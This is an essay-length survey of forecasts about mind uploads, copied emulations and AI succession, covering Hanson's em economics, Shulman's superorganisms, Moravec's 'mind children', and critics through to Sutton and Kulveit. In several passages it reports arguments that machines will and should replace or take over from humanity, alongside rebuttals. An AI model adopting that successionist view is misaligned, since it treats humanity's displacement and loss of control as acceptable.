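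Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads includes many of the same ideas. In it, uploads run at many speeds, keep backups, travel over ordinary communication lines and copy themselves. Hanson cites nobody for them.

Hanson paid more attention than Moravec to the drawbacks of each ability. Running a mind faster takes more hardware and power. He calculated that a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could move its limbs about 260 times faster than a full-sized one, and that a brain running at 260 times normal speed could fit inside its head. The brain would use about 16 watts, so the tiny person would glow in air and might have to live under water to keep cool. To a fast mind, the Earth would seem larger, computers would seem slow, and space colonization would look discouraging. Saving would also look less attractive, because an upload running a thousand times faster than a person, with money in an account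 that paid 5% a year, would wait a thousand subjective years to earn the first 5%.

Backups would make only those "who could afford it" nearly immortal. Travelling as a signal would expose a mind to theft. If pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they might make millions more and force them to work as tortured slaves in hidden places. Hanson therefore expected some uploads to prefer physical skulls that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in.

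Uploads would also have to decide which copies of a friend should get a Christmas card, and courts would have to decide which copies to punish for a crime that one of them committed. Hanson's workable, if imperfect, answer was to punish them all, mainly with fines, and let the family of copies insure itself. Some families would be loyal and others would quarrel constantly. Employers could copy a whole team that worked well together, which Hanson called a "team family". Democracies would have to reconsider "one man, one vote", although a large family of copies would have an obvious candidate to represent it.

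### From one contract lawyer to a subsistence wage

Hanson's argument about wages begins with an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her house, her spouse and her job, and the copy would have to live on what it earned. Hanson's essay gives no wage figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that firms spend $100 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, that a million human lawyers earn $100,000 each, and that an upload costs $3,000 a year to run, including repayments on the loan for its computer.

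The lawyer decides that the copy's life would be worth living at any income above $10,000. The going wage is ten times that, so she agrees to be copied, and the copy's life is well worth living even though it starts in debt.

She keeps accepting the same offer until the wage has fallen to $10,000. By then ten million lawyers are sharing the $100 billion. A human lawyer takes about twenty-five years to raise and train, but a copy can start work as soon as a factory delivers its computer.

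A second uploaded lawyer, equally able, would be content with $4,000. Her copies keep multiplying after the first lawyer's have stopped, until there are 25 million contract lawyers, 25 times as many as before, each working for $4,000. Nearly all of them are her copies, because the first lawyer's copies consider that too little to live on and human lawyers cannot live on it at all.

At this point only the second lawyer's values keep the wage above the cost of her hardware. Hanson agreed that few of the people today who would make productive uploads would work for a subsistence wage, so the wage would stop falling if values were fixed. But he expected values to change. Some of the 25 million copies would come to accept a little less than $4,000, and they would make more copies than the others. The wage would then drift down towards $3,000, below which no upload could afford to keep running.

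Hanson thought this selection would be fast because a copy, unlike a human child, starts with all of its original's values. Selection among people is very slow, and his example was the Hutterites, a North American religious group that had averaged nine children a family for a century and was still tiny. He expected investors to speed up selection among uploads by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson suggested that readers who hoped to become one of these much-copied people should ask how much they valued life when it was "hard and alien", and whether they could get along with people like themselves.

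He predicted that the most successful uploads would be those whose choices earned the best long-term return. They would spend money on training, or even on leisure, if it paid, so he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked having more copies would be numerous for a while but would lose out in the long run.

The argument assumes that nobody stops the copying and that willing uploads are too numerous to agree to keep wages high. Hanson allowed for one exception: training an upload for a new profession is expensive, so a family of copies might limit its numbers to earn back the cost, as a software company charges more than it costs to make another copy. Running faster would not help uploads escape low wages, because the wages in his argument are for work done, not time spent. An upload running a thousand times faster does a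 thousand times as much work but needs roughly a thousand times as much hardware. Human workers' wages would fall too, though he thought most people could still gain through what they owned.

*The Age of Em* reaches the same result. Hanson writes in a summary on the site of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that emulations' wages barely cover the cost of their existence. The emulations typically run at a thousand times human speed, the same round number Moravec chose.

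### Copies that last an hour

In 1994 Hanson wrote about the death of copies mainly as a business risk. An upload might make a copy of itself to try a venture that would probably fail but would pay very well if it worked. If the copy ran out of money, its creditors would evict it from its brain and body. Many people would refuse such a gamble. Others would regard it as not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences since the copy was made. Hanson expected this attitude to spread, because people who held it would take more of the profitable gambles.

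In the outline of his 2016 book, Hanson forecasts that most emulations will be temporary copies, or "spurs", that are deleted after they finish a short task. Reviewers give their working lives as a few minutes (Computational Complexity's *Robin Hansons Ems*, 2016) to a couple of subjective hours (Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*).

Part of the reason is fatigue. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's figures that a working mind loses about 0.1% of its performance every minute and recovers 1% for every minute of rest. People therefore need to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks, with at least one every hour or two. Hanson expects many tasks, and so many spurs, to last about an hour. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would get through that hour in 3.6 seconds.

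Alexander describes other uses of short-lived copies. In one, an employer saves a copy of a surgeon on a morning when she has slept well. The copy operates until it gets tired, then the employer deletes it and a fresh copy takes the next patient. In another, an emulation spends every day on holiday, while each morning a thousand copies of it start one day's work and end that night, so every worker remembers a life made up entirely of holidays.

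In Hanson's forecast, some spurs retire by running slowly instead of ending, whereas Moravec's patient uses the speed control to run faster. In Alexander's example, an emulation costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed it costs ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1% interest. It can therefore run indefinitely, though it experiences only about a week every twenty years.

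Moravec's rule and Hanson's comparison with a forgotten party both measure the loss from ending a copy by the time since it was made. But Moravec was saying when it would be wrong to destroy a copy, while Hanson was predicting which uploads would prosper. His prediction would hold even if those uploads were mistaken about death. It is hard to say whether they are, because someone who forgets a party still wakes up the next day, while a spur does not. Its original does, but that reassures the spur only if it thinks of the original as itself.

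Hanson's own moral view was less relaxed than the one he attributed to successful uploads. In a 2006 debate with the sociologist James Hughes, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he said he leaned towards treating copies as separate people because they would diverge quickly. Hughes mentioned David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send duplicates of themselves out to work. The duplicates last only 48 hours but still agonize over whether they have a right to live.

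### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, a researcher then visiting the Singularity Institute, developed the idea of short-lived copies further. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) starts from Hanson's wage result. If wages only just cover the cost of hardware, a lineage with a small productivity advantage can price out all the others. Shulman argued that the lineages with this advantage would be those whose members did not mind being deleted.

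Shulman described three ways to gain from copying emulations. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert and make a copy of that state for every short job. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. On Hanson's fatigue figures, cutting breaks would save only about a tenth of the working day, so most of the gain would have to come from avoiding sleep, boredom and bad days. A lineage could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best results and delete the rest. And it could test one copy's loyalty exhaustively, then make any number of equally loyal copies.

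That loyalty would fade as the copies had different experiences, so Shulman proposed deleting them before it did. Moravec's rule allows people to destroy copies that have not had time to diverge, while Shulman's lineages would destroy copies to keep them from diverging. Shulman called such a lineage a superorganism, and in a talk at Oxford that January he had compared such groups to social insects.

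Shulman thought some people already had attitudes that would make them suitable. He cited Hanson's 1994 comparison with a night of drinking, Parfit's view of survival, and the 2009 survey of philosophers on the matter transmitter. He argued that someone who rejected these views might still agree to die for a cause, as a soldier does, if other copies would carry on her life. He cited Hanson repeatedly on copying and wages, but mentioned Moravec only among writers who had warned that fast-multiplying minds could wipe out humanity.

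Hanson replied in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that all the workers in some range of jobs would be copies of one highly trained emulation, but he doubted that whole economies would become single organisms. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. Repeatedly restoring copies from one saved state loses that learning, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

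He also did not think that workers would need unusual devotion to accept deletion. Farmers have long accepted that they may starve if their land does not feed them. An emulation could agree before it was copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running, and ordinary contracts and property law would achieve most of what Shulman wanted from shared values.

### Where merging and the whales went

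Merging was central to Moravec's account of life as a program, but Hanson's forecast covers only the period before it. His 1994 essay gives "perhaps merging distinct copies or splitting off 'partials' of minds" as examples of the changes that would end the upload era, after which many of his conclusions might no longer apply.

Moravec and Hanson both saw that merging minds requires understanding them. Moravec wrote that merging would work only "if mind programs are adequately understood". He could assume that understanding because superintelligent machines come before uploads in his sequence. In Hanson's forecast, uploads come before the understanding, so engineers can copy minds easily but find it hard to merge them.

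Without merging, what a spur learns and feels in its hour of work is lost when the spur ends. If it could pass its memories back to the original, little would be lost, and there would be no need to compare its end to forgetting a party. Hanson's copy families are also recognizable only because each copy stays one person with a stable character. If minds pooled their memories, as Moravec imagined, it would be hard to say whose copies were multiplying or who had accepted the lowest wage.

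Hanson's essay does not discuss transferring the minds of whales and elephants. In it, investors pay for uploads because uploads can do paid work. *Mind Children* has no labour market for copies of people, because robots already do the work and no employer needs many copies of one person. The people who copy themselves also seem never to worry about paying for a second computer.

### Would the copies be paid at all?

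Under a post on Econlib (2016), a reader named Bill Woolsey asked why there should be so many emulations. The drive to reproduce once made human populations grow until people were poor, and birth control weakened that link. Emulations are not a by-product of anything enjoyable, so somebody has to want them. One answer, from Hanson's contract lawyer example, is that a few uploads willing to accept copies are enough if lenders expect to profit from those copies.

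Hughes and Hanson largely agreed on the economics, but Hughes thought the law should prevent the fall in wages. He suggested limits on copying, a maximum working week of 50 hours, and a rule giving uploads at least 30% of their computing time for their own enrichment. Hanson answered that pay far above the cost of making an upload would require preventing most uploads from existing. He guessed that unregulated wages might be a dollar a year, and doubted that regulation could raise them above ten dollars, because the incentive to evade it would keep growing. Hughes agreed that his rules would mean fewer uploads but saw no harm in that, because he thought people who might have existed have no rights. Hanson thought creating a life worth living was good, so he counted the missing uploads as a loss.

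Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan also agreed with him about the basic mechanism. In a post on Econlib, he wrote that Thomas Malthus's theory, in which population grows until wages reach subsistence, has been a colossal failure for humans but would finally work for minds that people can copy. But he disputed that the copies would be free workers who earned wages.

Caplan gave his reasons in a later post on Econlib (2016). Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would the law. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. He argued that an owner's only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that he does not know how much the worker can do, and that copying removes this uncertainty. The owner could run a few dozen copies, make their survival depend on good results, and demand the same output from all the others. As an example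 of skilled work done under threat of execution, Caplan cited the Soviet nuclear programme.

Hanson answered that he had never said emulations would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argued that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He thought the best comparison was with the few hundred most productive people alive, and asked who believed that torture would make them more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that he believed it, if they could not quit. Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery, found nothing to support Caplan, and posted a summary, *The Future of Slavery*. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, a post on another blog, Hansen (2016) called some of the summary's statements simply wrong.

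Slavery would make little difference to the price of labour. In the contract-lawyer example, an owner who did not need the lawyer's agreement would pay only the $3,000 that her hardware costs from the start. According to Alexander, Hanson saw little advantage in enslaving a worker who would accept subsistence wages anyway. But under slavery, a copy could be made without the lawyer judging that its life was worth living, and Hanson's hopeful view of low wages depends on that judgement.

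Caplan also asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson bases many of his predictions about emulations on how ordinary people behave. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90% of the details in *The Age of Em* would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people instead. Hanson thought that how docile emulations were mattered little for most of the book.

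Caplan's third objection was to Hanson's assumption that the economy would double every month. He listed obstacles such as zoning laws and scarce resources, and gave that growth rate a one-in-a-million chance even if emulations arrived. Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. The predicted fall in wages requires only that the number of copies grow faster than the wealth available to pay them, which could happen without a monthly doubling. Any bottleneck that slowed the building of computers would also slow the fall in wages.

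Alexander accepted most of what Hanson said about copying and pay, but thought the process would go beyond tired people on low wages. Employers would apply the equivalent of stimulants to the parts of the brain that matter for work, without bodily side effects, and whoever controlled an emulation's sense of reward would not need to offer it leisure. A comment on Hanson's blog similarly argued that if someone altered an emulation to do the same work with 10% less computing, its copies could take over an industry. In the contract-lawyer example, that would lower the floor from $3,000 to $2,700.

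In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the human habits Alexander expected employers to remove are often useful at work. He said that breaks raise output even for motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. He noted that Alexander wrote long essays while holding a demanding full-time job, and called him exactly the sort of person an emulation economy would copy, "pretty much just as he is". He made this claim only for the early part of the era and offered no long-term assurances.

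## Robots as humanity's children and successors

Unlike uploads, the intelligent robots in Moravec's forecast would never have been human. He called them mind children, meaning humanity's offspring by culture instead of by genes. He thought people should help them as parents help their children, and accept that the robots would one day take their place.

### Inheritance outside the genes

Moravec based the idea on a history of how living things pass on what works. "After Life" describes DNA as a tape of about a billion carefully chosen bits that controls the building of a human body. Natural selection assembled those bits over at least three billion years. It also produced animals that learn, and Moravec regarded learning as a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try a new behaviour without growing a new body. Some animals taught one another by example, and people taught through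 language, so a discovery could outlive the individual who made it. Foresight saved more time because people could drop a bad plan before trying it. Printing and computers then made it much quicker to store and spread ideas.

By Moravec's count, human DNA holds a billion bits of information. That is about 125 megabytes, roughly the plain text of two hundred books, so a village library holds more.

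Culture still depends on people, who have to read the books, mend the computers and raise the next generation of readers. In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that machines do a larger part of this work every year. He compared the machines of 1988 to newborns that need constant attention, and expected them to become as complex as people within a century. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves without help, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA, he wrote, "will find itself out of a job".

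Moravec worried little about the genes, which usually survive a person's death in children and other relatives. But much of what the person has learned is lost, which he called devastating for "our other half", the mind. A robot that carried on human knowledge would be that half's heir.

### A theory about clay

The outline of this argument comes from a theory about the origin of life. The Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith argued in *Genetic Takeover* (1982) that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A growing crystal can copy the pattern of the layer beneath, including its flaws, and he proposed that some patterns of flaws helped their crystals to grow or spread. In his account, some crystals came to produce organic molecules that were useful to them, and some of those molecules could copy themselves better than clay could. These molecules took over one function after another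 until they no longer needed the clay, and modern DNA descends from them.

Moravec applied the idea to people in *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989), which he first presented in September 1987 at a Los Alamos workshop on artificial life. In his version, human genes play the role of the clay. Culture began as something useful to human bodies, and machines will let it continue without those bodies. Tyler's *Memetic Takeover* cites both Cairns-Smith and Moravec and extends the takeover from genes to bodies. Tyler doubts that DNA's four bases are the best possible way to store information, or that 20 amino acids are the best possible building materials, so he expects engineered bodies to replace evolved ones as well.

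Few researchers on the origin of life now accept the clay theory, but Moravec needed it only as an example of how one kind of inheritance could replace another. The example supports his forecast that machines will replace people better than it supports his image of them as our children. In Cairns-Smith's account, the organic molecules did not copy the patterns in the clay. They were a separate line of replicators that were at first useful to the clay. By the same reasoning, machines could take over from people without inheriting anything people care about, so Moravec had to argue separately that they would inherit such things.

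### How far culture has overtaken genes

The first step in the forecast, that culture now changes people faster than genes do, has gained support. Moravec (1998) compared a village and a stone axe with Manhattan and a microprocessor in *Community life and chipped silicon*, a figure caption in *Robot*. He wrote that people evolved for over a million years to suit the village, and that culture produced the city much too fast for their biology to keep up. The economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood now go further, claiming, according to Nautilus, that culture has overtaken genetics as the leading force in human evolution.

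Waring and Wood expect a different outcome than Moravec did. Their preprint compares the change to the transitions that turned single cells into many-celled bodies and solitary insects into colonies. In their view, the new individuals would be human groups held together by culture, still made up of people. They also note that researchers disagree about how far humanity has gone in this direction. Their theory supports Moravec's starting point, but it is not evidence that culture will leave biology behind.

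So far culture has greatly increased the amount of human DNA in the world, as better farming, sanitation and medicine helped the population grow from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion today. This does not refute Moravec, because Cairns-Smith's organic molecules also helped the clay until they could manage without it. The growth so far is consistent with either a lasting partnership or the early stage of a takeover. The decisive event would be the arrival of machines that reproduce without people, and no machines can yet mine their own ore, make their own chips and build their own factories.

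Other writers reached similar forecasts without a theory of inheritance like Moravec's. Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that the universe may already be "postbiological", full of artificial intelligences produced by cultural evolution. Moravec had used the same word in 1988, but this is only weak evidence that he influenced Dick, because the earliest predecessors Dick names at the outset, MacGowan and Ordway, wrote in 1966.

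Moravec was inconsistent about whether people have any say. At the end of *Mind Children* he borrowed Richard Dawkins's description of evolution as a blind watchmaker and wrote that people had acquired "partial sight" and could guide the watchmaker's hand. Seven years later he told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that progress is inflicted on people just as natural evolution is. In the same interview he said the market would merely offer robots, and customers would buy each improved model because they liked it. These statements can all be true if millions of buyers each choose freely and nobody chooses the outcome, but then the sales figures would not show that anyone wanted robots to replace humanity.

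### From forecast to blessing

A person can accept the whole forecast and still hate the future it predicts. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a newspaper that people were creating their own successors by improving their machines. He concluded, perhaps not quite seriously, that people should declare war on the machines at once.

Moravec gave Platt three main reasons for welcoming the change. He wanted more possibilities than human life allows, and asked whether anyone wished for "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He also thought that sooner or later an ice age, an unstable sun, an incurable disease or a large meteor would threaten life on Earth, and that people could survive such disasters only by changing themselves fundamentally. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean humanity's extinction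 than a new generation of children means the extinction of the previous one.

The argument from disasters depends on the claim that robots continue humanity. If a meteor kills every human and the robots survive, their survival is good for humanity only if they already count as part of it. Someone who cares about minds in general, or about knowledge, could be glad the robots survived without needing to compare them to children.

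Comparing robots to children has some merit. Parents love adopted children, and teachers take pride in pupils who surpass them, so an heir need not share our DNA. Moravec also expected robots to learn their goals from people. But parents die whether or not they have children, and their children do not normally cause their deaths. In Moravec's forecast, robots displace people's human children as well as the parents. A woman who is content to die before her daughter may still object to a future that has no place for her daughter, even if robots inherit the family's language and taste in music.

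Moravec did not always treat the robots as separate beings. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity would have "produced a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. Somebody has to disappear only if humanity produces a successor. Uploaded people would count as humanity transformed and robots as its successors, so the comfort that uploading offers does not extend to people who stay human. In the same talk he recommended keeping the robots on Earth in service to people, without giving them a vote, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as heirs.

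### How his contemporaries told the story

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in a 1994 essay in *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the Earth but would be our children, and he credited Moravec with the idea of mind children. Minsky's own reasoning was medical. He expected people to replace worn-out parts of the body and the brain until they had made themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

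Minsky also thought that a mind would be small enough to move. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated that people add about two bits a second to long-term memory. Minsky calculated that at that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. That is only about three times the billion bits Moravec had allowed for human DNA. Landauer's estimate counts what people can later recall in tests and leaves out much of what a brain contains, such as the skills of seeing and moving that Moravec considered most of the mind.

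Ray Kurzweil, an inventor best known for software that reads printed text, avoided the question of who replaces whom by predicting that humans and machines would merge. Killheffer (1999) reviewed *Robot* together with Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for a science-fiction magazine. He reports that Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's capacity by 2019, a machine to match all human mental abilities by 2029, and most people to have moved into the network by 2099. Kurzweil illustrates the change through imaginary conversations with a woman called Molly. By the last chapter, her mind is so much larger than a human's that she uses only a tiny fraction of it to talk to him.

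Killheffer complained that Kurzweil hardly considered who could afford this or why they would want it. The second question is the harder one for the merging forecast. People who refused to merge would still live beside minds far more powerful than their own, so merging would remove the conflict between human parents and machine children only for those who took part.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made much the same forecast as Moravec in *March of the Machines* (1997), but meant it as a warning. He argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines that become more intelligent than people will dominate people. He imagines the year 2050 with machines in charge and human beings as their labourers. Because Warwick does not treat the machines as humanity's children, their rise to power reads as a conquest. He later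 had electronics implanted in his arm and argued that people should become partly machine to avoid falling behind, which was also Moravec's reason for uploading.

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in Japan, expected people to fight over whether to build machine successors. From around 1990 he wrote about "artilects", machines with minds vastly greater than human ones, and he set out his full forecast in *The Artilect War* (2005). One party, the Cosmists, would regard building artilects as humanity's destiny. The other, the Terrans, would think the risk of extinction too great and would have to attack before the Cosmists finished. He thought such a war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, could kill billions. De Garis himself leaned towards the Cosmists. The war may be far-fetched, but he noticed that disagreement about whether the machines are worthy heirs could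 affect whether anyone gets to build them, a point Moravec passes over in his forecast.

Calm acceptance of this outcome also predates Moravec. Killheffer found it in Arthur C. Clarke's 1962 "The Obsolescence of Man", which said that the machine was going to take over and asked, "why should we expect our species to be immortal?" By 1972 Clarke preferred a distant coexistence, with people living comfortably on Earth while the machines' culture went its own way. His earlier question is a poor reason for acceptance, because every individual dies too and nobody infers from this that people should not defend themselves.

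### The critics

Killheffer had expected to enjoy *Robot* and agreed with its argument in principle, so he was surprised by how strongly he resisted it. He wondered whether this was only nostalgia for a future in which people travelled to the stars, but he was inclined to think that no species should accept extinction without a fight. He quoted Moravec as admitting that the machines could "displace us from existence" and as being less alarmed by this than many people. Moravec offered the assurance that the machines would probably let the last humans live out their lives in peace and would preserve humanity "in some form". Killheffer wanted to know why anyone would choose such a future.

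Roger Penrose, the harshest reviewer, found Moravec's ideas horrific for a different reason. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), published shortly before his review of *Mind Children*, he argued that conscious understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. If he is right, robots could run the world while experiencing nothing. Most philosophers and logicians reject Penrose's argument, which rests on a theorem by Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal proof. But anyone unsure whether machines feel anything has the same reason to hesitate. When Platt raised the point, Moravec answered that if a robot seems conscious and claims to be, nobody can prove that it is not. That may be a good reason to treat a robot kindly, but it is a much weaker reason to leave it the world, since the mistake would be very hard to undo.

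N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, objected to the idea that culture can pass unchanged from people to machines. She opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's robot surgeon, whose operation struck her as a nightmare. She traced the thinking behind it to the information theory and cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, which encouraged people to treat information as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. She argued that information always needs some physical form, and that having a body shapes how people think. A robot could store every recipe ever written and still not inherit what cooking means to someone who gets hungry. Her objection applies to Moravec's claim that little of value would be lost, but not to his forecast, because machines could displace people without understanding them.

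Hayles also thought Moravec was less radical than he seemed, because the person who leaves the body behind in his operation is still a self-contained individual who treats that body as a possession. This view of the person is old in Western political thought. Her criticism fits his uploaded patient better than his later forecast of minds that pool their memories until they are no longer separate individuals.

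Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a much larger public. Wired's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) opens with his meeting Kurzweil and John Searle in a hotel bar, where Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them and Searle denied it. Joy quoted *Robot* at length, including a passage in which Moravec compared robots to the North American mammals that crossed the isthmus of Panama and wiped out almost all the marsupials of South America. Those mammals were the marsupials' competitors, not their children, so here Moravec himself described the future as a contest between species. Joy doubted that even uploading would leave anything recognizably human, and concluded that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous kinds of work on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

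Some critics objected mainly to the attitude behind the forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, opens with a quotation from the prologue of *Mind Children* and complains that advanced science has stopped trying to relieve human misery and now aims at "the elimination of human beings". Moravec did foresee that outcome, but he thought of it as keeping the best part of humanity, and any refutation of him has to address that claim.

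### Hanson's descendants

Hanson's early work on emulations did not use the metaphor of mind children. An emulated lawyer remembers her own childhood and has parents in the ordinary sense, so nobody needs a metaphor to connect her with humanity. Her copies are more closely related to her than any child could be. The image became useful to Hanson only when he turned to AI that had never been human.

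In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson opposes calls to pause AI research. He argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, however strange, over creatures that fight them. By "genes" he means whatever in a person shapes the behaviour of later generations, and he says that most of this has been culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AIs to get on with people, so they give them human tendencies such as humour, friendship and respect for law, which the AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson credits the phrase "mind children" to Moravec and Minsky. His argument from cultural inheritance is also close to Moravec's, so this image is one that later forecasters kept.

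Hanson supported the argument with a comparison to space travel. He thought it would be a mistake to oppose space travel on the grounds that settlers in space would eventually outnumber and perhaps kill people on Earth. His reason was that, before anyone has left, future space-dwellers and future Earth-dwellers are equally the descendants of people now alive. He added in brackets that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. But when the rivals are AIs, this exception covers nearly everyone with human children, and so most of the people Hanson was trying to persuade, because their children will be less suited than AIs to a world that rewards fast and easily copied minds.

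Some readers replied that AIs without human DNA are descendants only in a metaphorical sense. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that the word is a technical term in the general theory of selection. One thing is a descendant of another if the earlier thing caused it and the two have similar tendencies. By this definition, pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles are descendants, though of little value, since they share few features with the person and soon stop rolling. A computer virus and a novel that leads other authors to write similar ones also count. Hanson considered descendants more worth indulging if they inherit more from their ancestors, need more support, do less harm to other descendants, and are more likely to spread widely. He thought that advanced AIs would do well by these standards.

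Hanson defined "descendant" so broadly that it was no longer a metaphor to apply it to AIs, but the word lost most of its emotional force, because it now covered things like pebbles, which nobody loves as a parent. His argument therefore depends on how he ranks descendants. One of his four standards is how little harm a descendant does to the others, and the people who wanted a pause were worried about that harm. Classing AIs as descendants therefore doesn't settle the dispute until somebody has shown that they are safe.

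Hanson's appeal to natural selection also gives people no reason to agree with him. Natural selection favours men who father as many children as possible, but few people conclude that men should do so. A commenter on the post made the related point that people seldom care about descendants as such, and are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general. Hanson could reply that people who ignore selection will have less influence on the future. But that is a prediction, and a parent may reasonably prefer to have less influence if it comes through her own children.

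Another commenter on Overcoming Bias said he could be fairly sure that his children would not seem monstrous to him, because human biology limits how different they can be, but that only physics, and perhaps mathematics, limits a machine's values. Hanson's best answer is that developers do not pick machine minds at random from everything physics allows, and that AIs are, as he wrote, inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can. But a machine can learn to describe human values without acting on them, and the commenter's children would also have the feelings that those descriptions refer to.

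Hanson said that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who exist alongside them and indulgent towards descendants, and that future AIs are still descendants "today". His argument therefore applies only until powerful AIs exist in large numbers, when they will be rivals too and, by his own account, wariness will make sense. People who fear such AIs want to act before that point because they expect it to be too late by then.

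### Sutton's succession and the replies to it

The most prominent defence of the idea since Moravec's has come from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. In "AI Succession", a 2023 talk recorded for a conference in Shanghai, he said that people should prepare for the handover from humanity to AI and not fear it. Like Hanson, he credited Moravec, quoting the advice in *Robot* that people should give their mind children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

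Sutton set out the reasoning more fully in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings tend to gain the most resources and power. From these four premises he concluded that AIs, or AI-enhanced people, will inevitably take over. The last premise is close to Warwick's, and all four are about what will happen. Sutton based his judgement that this is good on an attitude toward the machines. People can think of them as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified, and he remarked that this seemed to be a matter of choice.

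Patel did not dispute the kinship, but he pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be very reluctant to hand over power to them. This is a better reply than rejecting Moravec's image of AIs as children, because parents owe their children a good deal but do not have to approve of whatever they become.

In October 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit used the theory of cultural evolution to criticize the successionists. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he argued that people who build AI or watch its progress find the risks painful to think about, so ideas that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable are likely to spread because they relieve that discomfort, whether or not they are true. This argument cannot show that Moravec was wrong, since true ideas can be comforting too. But if culture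 is a process of selection, as Moravec and Hanson say, the popularity of a belief about mind children reflects how well it spreads and is poor evidence that people have thought it through.

The phrase "mind children" has also changed meaning. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports a dinner in Silicon Valley at which the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having biological children. He said they could upload their consciousness instead. The host was offering immortality as a substitute for children, whereas Moravec had distinguished an upload, which prolongs someone's own life, from a mind child, which is a new being.

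### Moravec's view in 2026

Moravec returned to the subject in spring 2026, after almost two decades of public silence, when he agreed to an interview with Dan Kagan-Kans for *New York* magazine. Gwern drew up questions for the interview in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, including some on machine succession and the moral status of non-biological minds. The magazine published its profile in July. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), Moravec called himself a spectator, and he spends much of his time talking to ChatGPT, which he calls his artificial friend.

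Moravec's opinion of the handover to machines has hardly changed. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) reports that he still sees it as a natural succession of generations, since no species lasts forever, and finds no evil in it. He conceded that it might end in an Oedipal conflict, named after the Greek king who killed his father. That is darker than *Mind Children*, where the machines leave to seek their own fortunes and their aged parents quietly fade away.

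He did admit one mistake, which was expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that programmers wrote for particular functions. He was surprised by how quickly neural networks, which develop their abilities from data, learned to converse like people. Their success both strengthens and weakens his case for the robots as heirs. A network that learns from a vast body of human writing absorbs far more human culture than the household robots he described in the 1990s, so it has a better claim to be a child of the mind. But he had expected people to write laws and loyalty into the robots' programs, and he now thinks that nobody can fully control a neural network this way. Huxiu reports his conclusion that people will have to make way for the machines in any case.

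## Retired humans supported by taxed robot companies

Moravec expected people to have a long and comfortable retirement before they made way for the machines. He explained how to pay for it in his 1993 chapter "The Age of Robots" and kept the main idea in *Robot*. Companies with no human workers would earn nearly all the money, and human voters would tax those companies to pay everyone a pension. This would work only if people kept control of both the companies and the government when neither needed their labour.

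### How wages and spending dry up

Moravec began with the Industrial Revolution. Factories ruined millions of people who had worked at home and left them competing for too few factory jobs. Political struggles eventually halved the working day, so factories needed more workers and had to pay them better. Moravec thought this remedy would fail against robots, because the working day would have to shrink almost to nothing for everyone to have a job.

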